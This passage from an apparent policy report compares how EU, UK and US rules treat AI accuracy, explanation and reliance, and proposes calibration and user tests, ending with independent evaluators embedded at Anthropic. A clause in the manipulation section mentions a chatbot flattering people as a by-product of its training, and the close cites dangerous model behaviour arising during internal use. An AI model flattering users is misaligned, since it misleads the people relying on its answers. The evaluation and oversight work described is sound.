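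| 3 | Human oversight | In development in July 2026 |
| 4 | Accuracy | Separate project since August 2026 |

The July entries come from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), which did not yet list a part on accuracy. The page for part 4 in *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the German standards body DIN, gives 4 August as the project's start date and lists no draft. Another DIN page still gives part 2 its old title, "Accuracy and robustness", but the description below it mentions only transparency.

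StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes part 4 as requirements and guidance on accuracy for any sector, and StandICT.eu describes part 2 as the same for transparency. So the standards bodies, at least, treat accuracy as one component of trustworthiness. More specialised work on accuracy is under way, including a draft on evaluating computer vision, which could be relevant to the scan-reading tool.

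Providers will have to wait for most of this, because the only standard published by October 2026, on quality management, covers how a company organises its work. Until then, they can show compliance in other ways, but without the legal presumption in their favour.

CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to speed up AI standards by letting them skip the final vote if national members approved them at the earlier enquiry stage. Comments from that stage would then be addressed only in the next version. The two bodies call the measure exceptional and temporary, and the enquiry is still open to all national members and stakeholders. But if they use the measure for the trustworthiness framework, providers could start relying on a standard with known, uncorrected faults.

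Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the accuracy standard to specify how providers should choose, measure and document their metrics, but to leave the difficult value judgements to providers. European standards bodies usually avoid such judgements, and researchers don't agree on acceptable error rates. Such a standard would make declared accuracy figures easier to compare, but wouldn't show that they were high enough.

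### Does the Act leave most AI errors unregulated?

Li and colleagues think the EU AI Act relies too much on accuracy and also requires it of too few systems. These criticisms are compatible because they want the Act to require accuracy of more systems and to combine it with other safeguards.

Their second complaint is partly right. Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems, so a general chatbot has no legal duty under the Act to reach an appropriate level of accuracy. They list three important uses that they say the Act leaves unclassified: evaluating CVs, summarising legal documents and advising on health. Annex III and the rules on regulated products show that this is too simple:

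| Use | High-risk | Usually not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating CVs | Software intended for recruiting or selecting people | Feedback for someone improving their own CV |
| Summarising legal documents | Tools intended to help judges research or interpret facts and law | Tools for lawyers and their clients |
| Advising on health | Emergency patient triage; medical devices that need an outside check | General chatbots that people ask about symptoms |

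CV evaluation is Li and colleagues' weakest example. Annex III lists software for analysing and filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, and they name employment as a high-risk area in the same paragraph as this example. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. But it never exempts systems that profile people, and software that scores applicants normally does.

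A recruiter who pastes CVs into a general chatbot is a more difficult case, because the chatbot's provider may never have intended it for recruitment. Under Article 25, a company that makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose takes on the provider's duties. The employer would then be responsible for the accuracy of a model it didn't build and can't inspect. So the Act regulates this use, but the rule will be hard to follow and enforce. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that the Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. These may help with borderline cases.

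The examples of legal and health advice are more convincing. A lawyer's research tool can cite cases that don't exist, and a chatbot can tell someone with a serious illness to rest at home, but neither is necessarily a high-risk system.

Li and colleagues also point out that the listed systemic risks of general-purpose models do not include hallucination. They say the safety chapter of the Code of Practice for these models covers risks such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and that it is unclear whether harm from hallucinations fits any of these. They add that the extra duties for models with systemic risk depend mainly on computing power. The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, although smaller models can mislead people too.

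Hallucination is omitted because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and weaker models also make things up. Hallucination is also more a cause of harm than a kind of harm, and a list of dangers need not name every cause. Still, Li and colleagues are right that many small errors spread across millions of conversations could do a great deal of damage, and the Act has no accuracy requirement for most of those conversations.

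They overstate their case on manipulation when they write that the Act bans it only if it is intentional, subliminal and causes appreciable harm. Article 5 does require significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it. But it covers deceptive techniques as well as subliminal ones, and applies if they have either the objective or the effect of seriously distorting people's behaviour. Its wording is "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", which could still exclude a chatbot that flatters people only as a by-product of its training.

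Li and colleagues' chart matching EU rules to the risks they address lists Article 15 and the duties for general-purpose models under untrustworthiness. The most serious weakness in their critique is that this list leaves out Articles 13, 14 and 86, which come closest to their own requirements that users rely on AI sensibly and can interpret its answers. Those articles apply only to high-risk systems, so they do little to address the concern about ordinary chatbots. But they do show that the Act doesn't treat accuracy as sufficient for the systems it regulates most strictly.

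### Could compliance turn accuracy into the main test?

The Act's text therefore doesn't equate trustworthiness with accuracy, but the way companies demonstrate compliance could. The file on the scan-reading tool might state that the tool finds 90% of cases, describe the test data, and explain that the manual warns doctors about automation bias and that the screen has an override button. An inspector can ask for the data and repeat the accuracy test, but for oversight can only confirm that the warning and the button exist, because there is no result to check.

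The Act contributes to this imbalance. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness (*Article 15*, artificialintelligenceact.eu), but Articles 13 and 14 contain no similar instruction for interpretability or oversight. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found it uncertain whether anyone was developing the accuracy benchmarks. They worry that providers will follow the usual machine learning practice of comparing models by their scores without considering how errors would affect people.

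Other parts of the Act suggest that it doesn't equate trustworthiness with accuracy. Providers must assess the necessary human oversight measures in their technical documentation, and the maximum fine for neglecting oversight is the same as for inadequate accuracy. The standards bodies are also working on oversight and transparency separately. If their standards require tests with real users, inspectors will have results to examine, but if they require only manuals and warnings, a provider could comply without knowing whether doctors notice when the tool is wrong.

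Most providers of Annex III systems will assess themselves, so the assessments will depend heavily on which evidence they choose to collect. An accuracy test on stored data is cheap and easy to repeat after every update, whereas a trial with doctors or recruiters takes time and may produce an embarrassing result. Researchers who evaluate legal AI already rely mostly on metrics of correct prediction, without legal pressure to do so, and companies have even more reason to choose the cheaper test. But nobody can observe what companies will do until the Act's high-risk requirements apply.

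## How do other rules treat accuracy, reliance and explanation?

The AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply yet, but other rules already cover some of the same systems. These rules emphasise different qualities, such as whether a statement about one person is true or whether a doctor can check a recommendation.

### Accuracy about a person

The accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, requires organisations to keep personal data (information about an identifiable person) accurate and, where necessary, up to date. They must also take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that is inaccurate for the purpose they use it for.

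Accuracy under this principle differs from statistical accuracy. Suppose a chatbot answers one question about each of a million people and gets 99.9% right. Its statistical accuracy is excellent, but it has made false statements about 1,000 people, any of whom could complain. A chatbot that usually gets chemistry wrong doesn't breach the principle, because its mistakes aren't about anyone.

Data protection authorities connect a model's statistical accuracy with the accuracy of its data. Li and colleagues quote European guidance that treats the first as an indicator of the second. They also describe how Sweden's authority uses the accuracy principle as a practical tool against hallucination. The authority highlights measures such as having a model look up documents before it answers, setting confidence thresholds and adding human review. A report for the European Data Protection Board, which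 coordinates the national authorities, separates the accuracy of an AI agent's final result from the accuracy of each step. Checking the steps comes closer than checking the result to examining whether an answer is well grounded.

The UK kept the accuracy principle when it left the EU, and its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has most clearly distinguished that principle from statistical accuracy. Its guidance on AI said that a system does not have to be 100% statistically accurate to comply. It also said that organisations should record a prediction about someone as a statistically informed guess, not as a fact.

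In a 2024 consultation on generative AI, the ICO said that a model's purpose determines how accurate its outputs must be. A model that helps game designers invent storylines may not need accurate outputs, but one that summarises customers' complaints must produce summaries that match the documents and get the customer's details right.

Li and colleagues cite this consultation as an example of regulators putting accuracy first. The consultation was indeed about accuracy, but the ICO also considered how people use the outputs. It suggested that developers of consumer tools could show confidence scores and research whether users understand and follow advice about appropriate use. Few other regulators have come as close to recommending that developers measure reliance.

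### The man ChatGPT called a murderer

When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was, it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* (2025). None of this was true, but Irish Legal News' *GDPR complaint after ChatGPT accuses man of murdering children* reports that the story included the real number and gender of his children and the name of his home town. These correct details made the false claim more believable, as real scholars' names do in an invented citation.

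The Austrian privacy group noyb (2025) filed a complaint against OpenAI with Norway's data protection authority on 20 March 2025, arguing that defamatory output from OpenAI's model breached the accuracy principle. It wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and retrain the model so that it stops producing inaccurate results.

OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations* quotes noyb's reply that a company can't spread false information and then add a small disclaimer saying it may not be true. If the regulator agrees, a warning that leaves users to check ChatGPT's output will not satisfy the GDPR. The maximum fine is 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

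It is less clear what a correction would involve. ChatGPT may have produced the claim that Holmen was a murderer from patterns in its training data, so there may be no stored sentence to find and change, as there would be in an ordinary file. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* mentions an earlier noyb complaint, from 2024, about a wrong date of birth. OpenAI said then that it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts.

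ChatGPT no longer generates the story about Holmen, and noyb attributes this change to ChatGPT's new ability to search the web. The change helps Holmen, but the model might still generate the story without search results.

By 30 June 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission had taken over as lead authority, according to noyb's case log. The log's latest version, from about November 2026, still lists the complaint as pending, 20 months after noyb filed it. The complaint about the date of birth also went to the Irish authority, and noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* lists it as pending too.

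Even if noyb wins, the principle will cover only part of what makes an answer trustworthy. If a chatbot guesses someone's birthday correctly, the data is accurate even though the chatbot had no good basis for it. A lawyer who relies on an invented court case can't use the principle if it isn't about a real person.

### What must a company explain about an automated decision?

The GDPR also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. On 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice explained what this means in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the agency's automated check rated the customer's credit as too poor.

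The court held that the person must receive an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. For instance, a credit agency could tell an applicant that they would have passed if they hadn't missed a payment in the past year.

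If the company says the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see.

The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation, so a company that gives a plausible but invented reason would not comply. The court's suggestion is also practical, because a company can test such a statement by changing the input and running the system again.

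But this kind of explanation doesn't show whether the reason was good. An applicant who learns that a different postcode would have changed the result knows that the system used the postcode, but not whether postcodes help predict who repays loans. The explanation mainly helps people contest a decision.

The right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Unlike the AI Act's right to an explanation, it doesn't depend on whether the system is high-risk. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

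How much people rely on a system can therefore determine whether the right applies. A bank whose staff always follow the score can't easily avoid the rule by saying that staff make the decisions. Applicants will find such reliance hard to prove, however, because they rarely see how often staff overrule the software. A patient whose doctor examines the scan and uses the tool as a second opinion would probably have no such right.

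### The US test: can a doctor review the basis?

In the United States, a 2016 law called the 21st Century Cures Act exempted some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device. This is software that helps professionals decide how to prevent, diagnose or treat a disease. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), set out the four conditions for the exemption:

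1. The software does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as continuous heart readings.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a professional's decision or offers recommendations.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

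The scan-reading tool fails the first condition because it analyses images, so the FDA regulates it as a device however well it explains its results. The status of many tools that work from written records depends on the fourth condition. The developer usually judges first whether its product qualifies, and the FDA can disagree.

The current guidance dates from January 2026, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) still listed it as final in September. To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers tell professionals in plain language:

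- what the software is for, who should use it and for which patients
- what information it needs about a patient, and of what quality
- how the developer built and tested the algorithm, on what data and with what results
- what is known and unknown about the particular patient, including any missing data

These recommendations aren't binding, and developers can enable independent review in other ways.

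One of the FDA's examples shows how a well-tested tool can fail. The software reads a patient's records, including the latest mammogram report, and lists options for follow-up. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and provides a summary of the software's performance based on cancers found later. The decision isn't urgent, and the doctor has enough time and training to assess the evidence.

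The tool still fails for three reasons. The doctor can't tell exactly which information from the records the tool uses. The developer doesn't say whether the training and test data were independent, or how the cases varied by site, breast density or ethnicity, so the doctor can't judge whether the results apply to other patients. Nothing shows which variables most influenced the recommendation.

Higher accuracy would not solve any of these problems. The four conditions set no minimum accuracy, so a less accurate tool could qualify if it showed doctors the basis for its advice.

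The guidance gives two other examples of tools that rank approved treatments by searching a database of clinical studies, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer tool is not regulated as a device because it identifies the full study reports, summarises how strong each study is, and shows which studies best match the patient. The depression tool is still regulated as a device because it does not provide the full reports or identify the best matches.

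If a tool fails the test, its developer has to follow the rules for medical devices, which may require evidence of safety and effectiveness before sale. In effect, the law lets doctors' scrutiny replace some of the regulator's. This partly reconciles the views of Cynthia Rudin, who wants models that people can read, and Alex John London, who thinks doctors should judge tools by their results. A readable tool can reach doctors with less regulation, and an opaque one can still reach them if its developer satisfies the FDA.

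#### Urgent decisions

The FDA holds that software for urgent decisions can't meet the fourth condition, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review anything. It also says automation bias increases when people must act quickly. Software can escape device regulation if it estimates a patient's general risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but not if it predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours.

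In the 2022 version of the guidance, urgency counted under the third condition. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says that moving it to the fourth condition didn't change the FDA's overall approach. Covington also notes that the FDA still hasn't defined when a decision is "time-critical". A day is apparently too short and a year is long enough, but developers have to guess about much of the range in between.

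The 2026 guidance is more lenient about software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA interprets the third condition as requiring software to offer options rather than a specific instruction. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. This makes sense where any other options on a list would be bad ones. However, more doctors will see a single answer, and they may be more likely to accept it without looking further.

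#### Reviewing in theory and in practice

The fourth condition comes closest of all these rules to requiring appropriate reliance, but it depends on whether the software is intended to make review possible, not on whether doctors catch its mistakes. A doctor with access to 20 full study reports may never open one, and most clinicians in the chest X-ray experiment did not act on heat maps that showed the model was biased.

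The FDA warns developers against overloading doctors with information and says they may "in some cases" need to test their software with users. A developer can still qualify without measuring how many wrong recommendations doctors accept.

The exemption also covers only software for professionals. If the software gives recommendations to patients or their carers, the FDA treats it as a device, which is reasonable because most patients couldn't assess a clinical study even with plenty of time.

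### NIST: performance as the foundation

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary framework in January 2023 to help organisations manage the risks of AI. One of its chapters, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), describes trustworthy systems as "valid and reliable" and names six further characteristics:

- safety
- security, along with the ability to withstand failures and attacks or recover from them
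- accountability, which depends on transparency
- explainability and interpretability
- protection of privacy
- fairness, including control of harmful bias

NIST's framework treats being valid and reliable as a necessary condition of trustworthiness, so its diagram shows "Valid and reliable" as the base. The framework uses "valid" to describe performance, not epistemic validity. A system is valid if objective evidence confirms that it meets the requirements for a specific use, and reliable if it performs as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions.

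The framework defines accuracy as closeness to true values, or to values that people accept as true. This is close to the narrow meaning, but the framework's advice on measuring accuracy is much broader. Organisations should consider false positives and false negatives, use realistic test data, and check whether results hold outside the training conditions. They should also consider "human-AI teaming", meaning how people and the system perform together. An organisation that followed this advice would test the scan-reading tool with doctors as well as on stored scans.

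NIST says that accuracy alone is not enough. It lists "accurate but opaque and uninterpretable systems" as undesirable, along with secure but unfair systems and transparent but inaccurate ones. It also describes trustworthiness as only as strong as its weakest characteristic. By that standard, raising the scan-reading tool's accuracy from 95% to 99% would not make it more trustworthy if its weakest point were its security. Taken literally, the standard is too strict, and NIST itself says that the characteristics matter to different degrees in different settings. But the standard is a useful warning against averaging the characteristics into one score, which would let high accuracy hide a serious weakness.

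NIST uses "explainability" for how a system reached a decision, which is closer to what "interpretability" usually means in this debate. It uses "interpretability" for why the system made the decision and what the output means to the user. NIST includes both, while the AI Act leaves open which kind of information deployers are entitled to.

The framework is less convincing in its claim that transparency increases confidence in a system by helping people understand it. Explanations don't reliably raise trust, and more confidence is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy.

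NIST has not yet replaced its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), but a notice above the document says that a revision is in progress. The notice adds that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The instruction doesn't mention the framework's "valid and reliable" base, but it could affect what the framework says about fairness.

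NIST has added material for particular uses. Its 2024 profile for generative AI lists "confabulation" (hallucination) as a separate risk. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page also announces an April 2026 concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure.

NIST could easily make its framework broad because nobody has to follow it. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement, usually that of people in the organisation that wants to use the system. It says that a broad set of interested parties should inform the decision to deploy, but it doesn't require companies to consult anyone.

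### "Truth-seeking" models for the US government

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, which the law firm Crowell & Moring summarises in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical and scientific accuracy, and indicate when the evidence is missing or conflicting. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for them.

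A model with a high accuracy score could still violate the first principle by giving confident guesses whenever it lacks the information to answer.

On 11 December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal spending, issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). These instructions gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to make compliance a term of their contracts and to set up a way for staff to report outputs that violate the principles. They expire after two years unless OMB decides otherwise. In May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) told its contracting staff to include the principles in all new solicitations and orders for language models.

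Vendors show compliance mostly through documents. According to CDO Magazine, acceptable evidence includes summaries of a model's training, evaluation scores, resources for developers and ways for users to give feedback. Agencies should not ask for model weights, the internal numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) reports that the information agencies must obtain varies from case to case. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reports that vendors must also measure and disclose political bias.

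The value of this evidence depends on which evaluations an agency accepts. Many benchmarks give no credit for an answer of "I don't know". An agency that relied on one of them would favour models that guess, contrary to its own rule about uncertainty. A test that deducts points for wrong answers would fit the rule much better.

#### Arguments for and against

The order cites examples to justify its requirements, including an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and the American Founding Fathers. These factual errors resulted from a developer's deliberate choices, and a customer is entitled to refuse a product that makes them. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, told the Associated Press that the order was "pretty light touch". In his view, it does not prohibit an ideological agenda and only requires companies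 to disclose any intentional steering.

Jim Secreto, a former Commerce Department official in the Biden administration, told the same agency that the government was using contracts as leverage and that this would push companies to censor themselves to keep its business. The order lends his argument some support, because a vendor that loses a contract for non-compliance must pay for shutting its system down.

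Chilson's argument works well for disclosure. Agencies can judge a model better if they know what instructions its developer gave it, whatever their politics. It works less well for truth-seeking, which is a standard for the model's outputs. On a question with a checkable answer, such as the date of a battle, the standard amounts to accuracy plus honesty about uncertainty, and few people would object. On politically disputed questions, there may be no agreed reference for judging accuracy. The agency that decides whether a vendor has complied also belongs to an administration with a stake in the answer, so the vendor could reasonably conclude that the safest answer is the one officials would like.

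The rule also includes little about the people who use the models. A civil servant who notices a biased answer can report it, but agencies don't have to find out how many false answers their staff accept.

### The rules compared

The last column of this table uses the three parts of trustworthiness that Li and colleagues distinguish: epistemic validity, users' reliance and interpretability.

| Rule | What it measures | Who judges | What it leaves out |
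|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR accuracy principle | Whether data about a person is correct for its purpose | The organisation, then data protection authorities and courts | All three, although some authorities' guidance covers reliance |
| GDPR right to an explanation | Whether a person can understand how their data led to a decision | The organisation, then authorities and courts | Epistemic validity; reliance affects only whether the right applies |
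| US exemption for clinical decision support | Whether a professional can review the basis of a recommendation | The developer, then the FDA | Whether professionals actually catch errors |
| NIST framework | Performance in a specific use, plus six other characteristics | The organisation itself | Epistemic validity of single outputs; the rest is voluntary |
| US "truth-seeking" rule | Truthfulness, openness about uncertainty, and political neutrality | The agency buying the model | Reliance, and most of interpretability |

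## What could regulators require besides accuracy?

None of the rules compared above requires anyone to count how often users accept wrong outputs. Li and colleagues propose an "epistemic impact assessment", which would look for outputs that seem accurate but are poorly justified, badly calibrated or likely to make people rely on them too much. They would build it into existing procedures, such as the AI Act's fundamental rights assessments, and divide the work among three audits, following a scheme by Jakob Mökander and colleagues. An audit of the provider would check, among other things, whether it tells customers about known weaknesses. Before release, an audit of the model would test its calibration and how readily it declines questions. The deployer would audit the application in use, including whether people can check and contest its outputs.

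Li and colleagues suggest this for future work, without giving thresholds or costs. Such an assessment could easily become another long document, so its value depends on which results it must include.

### Calibration and errors on answered questions

Regulators could most easily add a requirement that providers report a system's calibration, the share of questions it answers, and the error rate among those answers. A provider that recorded the system's confidence during an accuracy test already has nearly everything it needs for this report. An independent assessor could repeat the calculation on data the provider has never seen.

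Each figure is easy to game by itself. A chatbot can reach a low error rate by answering only easy questions, so the regulator also needs to know how many questions it declined. The regulator could ask for the error rate on the half of the questions the chatbot is most confident about, then on the top 80%, then on all of them.

Good overall calibration can also hide unfair errors. Suppose a recruitment tool assigns 80% confidence to its assessment of every applicant. If it is right about 90% of younger applicants and 70% of an equal number of older ones, its overall calibration is perfect, but its confidence is 10 points too high for the older group. Providers would therefore have to report calibration by group.

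Developers can train models to do better on these measures. Li and colleagues cite a method that rewards language models for recognising their limits and seeking help instead of bluffing. A test that deducts points for wrong answers creates a similar incentive, though someone has to decide how large the deduction should be.

### Tests with real users

In a reliance test, people like the intended users would work through realistic cases, some with wrong outputs. Testers would count how many wrong outputs the users accept and how many right ones they reject. If testers counted only the accepted wrong outputs, a provider could pass by designing a screen that makes people doubt everything.

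Requiring the test by law would make sense for high-risk systems whose providers count human oversight as a safeguard. If a provider says that doctors will catch its tool's mistakes, a regulator can reasonably ask for evidence that they do. The provider would pay for an outside body to run the test.

Measuring the share of errors that users catch costs more than reporting calibration. Estimating that share to within 10 percentage points requires about 100 independent encounters between a user and an error. Suppose 30 recruiters each judge 40 applications, and the system's output is wrong for 10 of the 40. That gives 300 encounters, which is probably enough even though one person's decisions tend to be similar. At two minutes per application and €50 an hour (invented figures), the recruiters' time would cost €2,000. Designing the test and establishing the right answers would probably cost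 more. If the users are specialist doctors, they are expensive and hard to recruit.

A provider could choose unusually careful testers, give them more time than they would have at work, or plant errors that are easy to spot. Even an honest test may overstate how well users catch errors, because they know someone is watching and see far more errors than usual. The outside body could reduce these problems by using mistakes the system has actually made, and by hiding a few cases with known answers in ordinary work after release. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags.

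### A recruitment tool assessed twice

All the numbers in this example are invented. Two tools tell recruiters whether to invite an applicant to an interview. A regulator tests both on 1,000 old applications, for which an expert panel has decided who deserved an interview, and then watches recruiters use them.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Right without human review | 900 | 870 |
| Stated confidence | 98% for all 1,000 | 95% for 800, 55% for 200 |
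| Share right at that confidence | 90% | 95% and 55% |
| Calibration error | 8 points | 0 points |
| Wrong outputs that recruiters corrected | 10 of 100 | 67 of 130 |
| Right outputs that recruiters overruled | 18 of 900 | 19 of 870 |
| Right after human review | 892 | 918 |

If the regulator's only requirement is 85% accuracy, both tools pass, and an employer comparing their scores would buy A. If the regulator also requires a calibration error of at most 3 points and at least 90% correct decisions after review, A fails both new requirements and B passes all three.

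B does better because recruiters concentrate on the 200 applications it marks as uncertain, which include 90 of its 130 mistakes. A doesn't show recruiters which applications to check, and their review makes its results slightly worse.

B's advantage depends on whether recruiters use its confidence figures. If they ignored the figures and corrected and overruled B at the same rates as A, they would get only about 866 decisions right, and A would be the better tool. The regulator can't know which will happen without the user test. B also takes more work, since reading 200 uncertain applications for ten minutes each takes about 33 hours.

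### Sources and reasons that people can check

Li and colleagues want outputs people can verify and reasoning they can question. For a chatbot that cites documents, an auditor can randomly sample its claims and count how many cite a real source that supports them. If all 300 claims in a sample pass, the true failure rate is probably below 1%. At five minutes per claim, the check takes 25 hours.

Li and colleagues point out that AI has made plausible text very easy to produce, while readers now have to work much harder to judge whether it is reliable. Requiring providers to supply sources would move some of that work back to them.

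A provider could game a requirement to cite sources by citing them for obvious statements and omitting them for doubtful ones. It could also have the system write an answer first and then search for a page that agrees with it. The auditor should therefore choose which claims to check, count any without a source as failures, and check whether the sources are reliable.

For AI search tools, Li and colleagues would also require providers to disclose which languages and regions their sources come from, and what share comes from business partners. This could expose commercial bias. They want models to present competing views on contentious topics, which is riskier because an answer can draw on varied sources and still be poorly grounded, and giving space to every view on a settled question can mislead people. Li and colleagues accept that rules should depend on the use, since making things up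 is a fault in legal advice but can be an advantage in fiction.

A tool that scores applicants has no documents to cite, but its provider can say which changes to an application would have changed the result, which is the kind of explanation the EU Court of Justice suggested. Auditors or applicants should choose some of the changes to test, because a provider might mention only the factors that sound fair.

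### Validation in place of explanation

Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel prefer validation where explanation is impractical. They would let providers sell an opaque system once it had proved reliable. They would limit an explainable but untested system to experiments and other low-stakes settings. A system that was neither explainable nor reliable would need audits and stress tests before anyone used it, and lawmakers might have to ban it.

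Independent bodies would test high-risk systems. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel say that validation often costs less than explanation, but they give no figures. They want governments to fund shared test data and computing power so that small companies can afford validation. They also suggest strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it wasn't careless, giving it a reason to test thoroughly.

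After an AI tool is released, it can be hard to find out what the right answers were. An employer that uses a hiring tool sees how well the people it hired do their jobs but never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. It could interview a random sample of them. If the tool turns down 800 of 1,000 applicants, a 5% sample means 40 extra interviews. Otherwise, the tool could be rejecting every good candidate over 50 and the employer's performance records wouldn't show it.

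Providers could game monitoring by counting only the errors that customers report, or by presenting each update as a new product with a clean record. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel also concede that researchers still need to find out how far anyone can validate systems that keep changing.

Validation can replace explanation when a hospital or employer is deciding whether to use a tool. It helps a rejected applicant much less, because the applicant can't contest a decision by citing the tool's average record. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel would still require providers to disclose their data, methods and known limits, and to have a fallback, such as human oversight, in sensitive uses.

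### A say for the people affected

All these tests need thresholds, and where to set them depends on which errors people consider worse. A panel of affected people could judge how bad each kind of error is and leave the calculations to experts.

Suppose a panel of job applicants decides that a wrongful rejection is four times as bad as a pointless interview. One tool makes 30 wrongful rejections and causes 80 pointless interviews, for a total harm of 200. Another makes 15 wrongful rejections and causes 120 pointless interviews, for a total of 180. The second tool does less harm by the panel's weights, although it makes more errors (135 versus 110).

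A regulator could convene one panel for each category of systems, which would cost less than a panel for every product and be harder for a provider to manipulate. Providers that run their own consultations could pick friendly participants, consult them only after settling the design, or describe a 2% error rate as 98% success. An inspector can check when a consultation took place and whether the provider explained any departure from the advice it received.

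People seem able to make such judgements. In British government research that Laux and colleagues describe, participants considered each use of data science separately. They asked whether the aim was worthwhile and whether the method improved on older ones before weighing the risks. People who can't assess the technology can still judge the experts, for example by whether those experts accept outside review.

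But public preferences can conflict with people's rights. In the study of forecasts about reoffending, participants minded more when an algorithm wrongly cleared someone than when it wrongly predicted a crime. Many criminal law systems instead give the highest priority to not punishing the innocent. A panel's advice should therefore stay within legal limits.

### Continuing scrutiny of the organisation

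Laux and colleagues call for repeated controls, communication and accountability. They point out that someone has to actually hold a company to account, not just be able to. Most citizens lack the time and expertise to do this, so they need impartial intermediaries who report in terms the public can understand. A regulator could stop these intermediaries from courting repeat business by assigning them itself and paying them from a levy on the industry.

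#### Evaluators inside AI companies

Two leading AI companies began a more intensive kind of scrutiny in autumn 2026. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. A Ukrainian news article, Sizov's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), quotes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools, much like the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can make them remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

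Outside evaluators used to test models mostly just before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from an organisation that does such testing itself, argues that this is too late. Dangerous behaviour can arise while only a company's own staff are using its model, and much depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use.

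METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the value and limits of access. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, and METR accepted no payment.

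Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this report, a broader right than the one it described in October. METR could only describe what was missing. Redactions had mattered less in an earlier exercise at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, except where noted, it leaves out nothing important to its conclusions.

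A committee of British MPs asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December to give the committee the full report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Outsiders can still add something a company might not volunteer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

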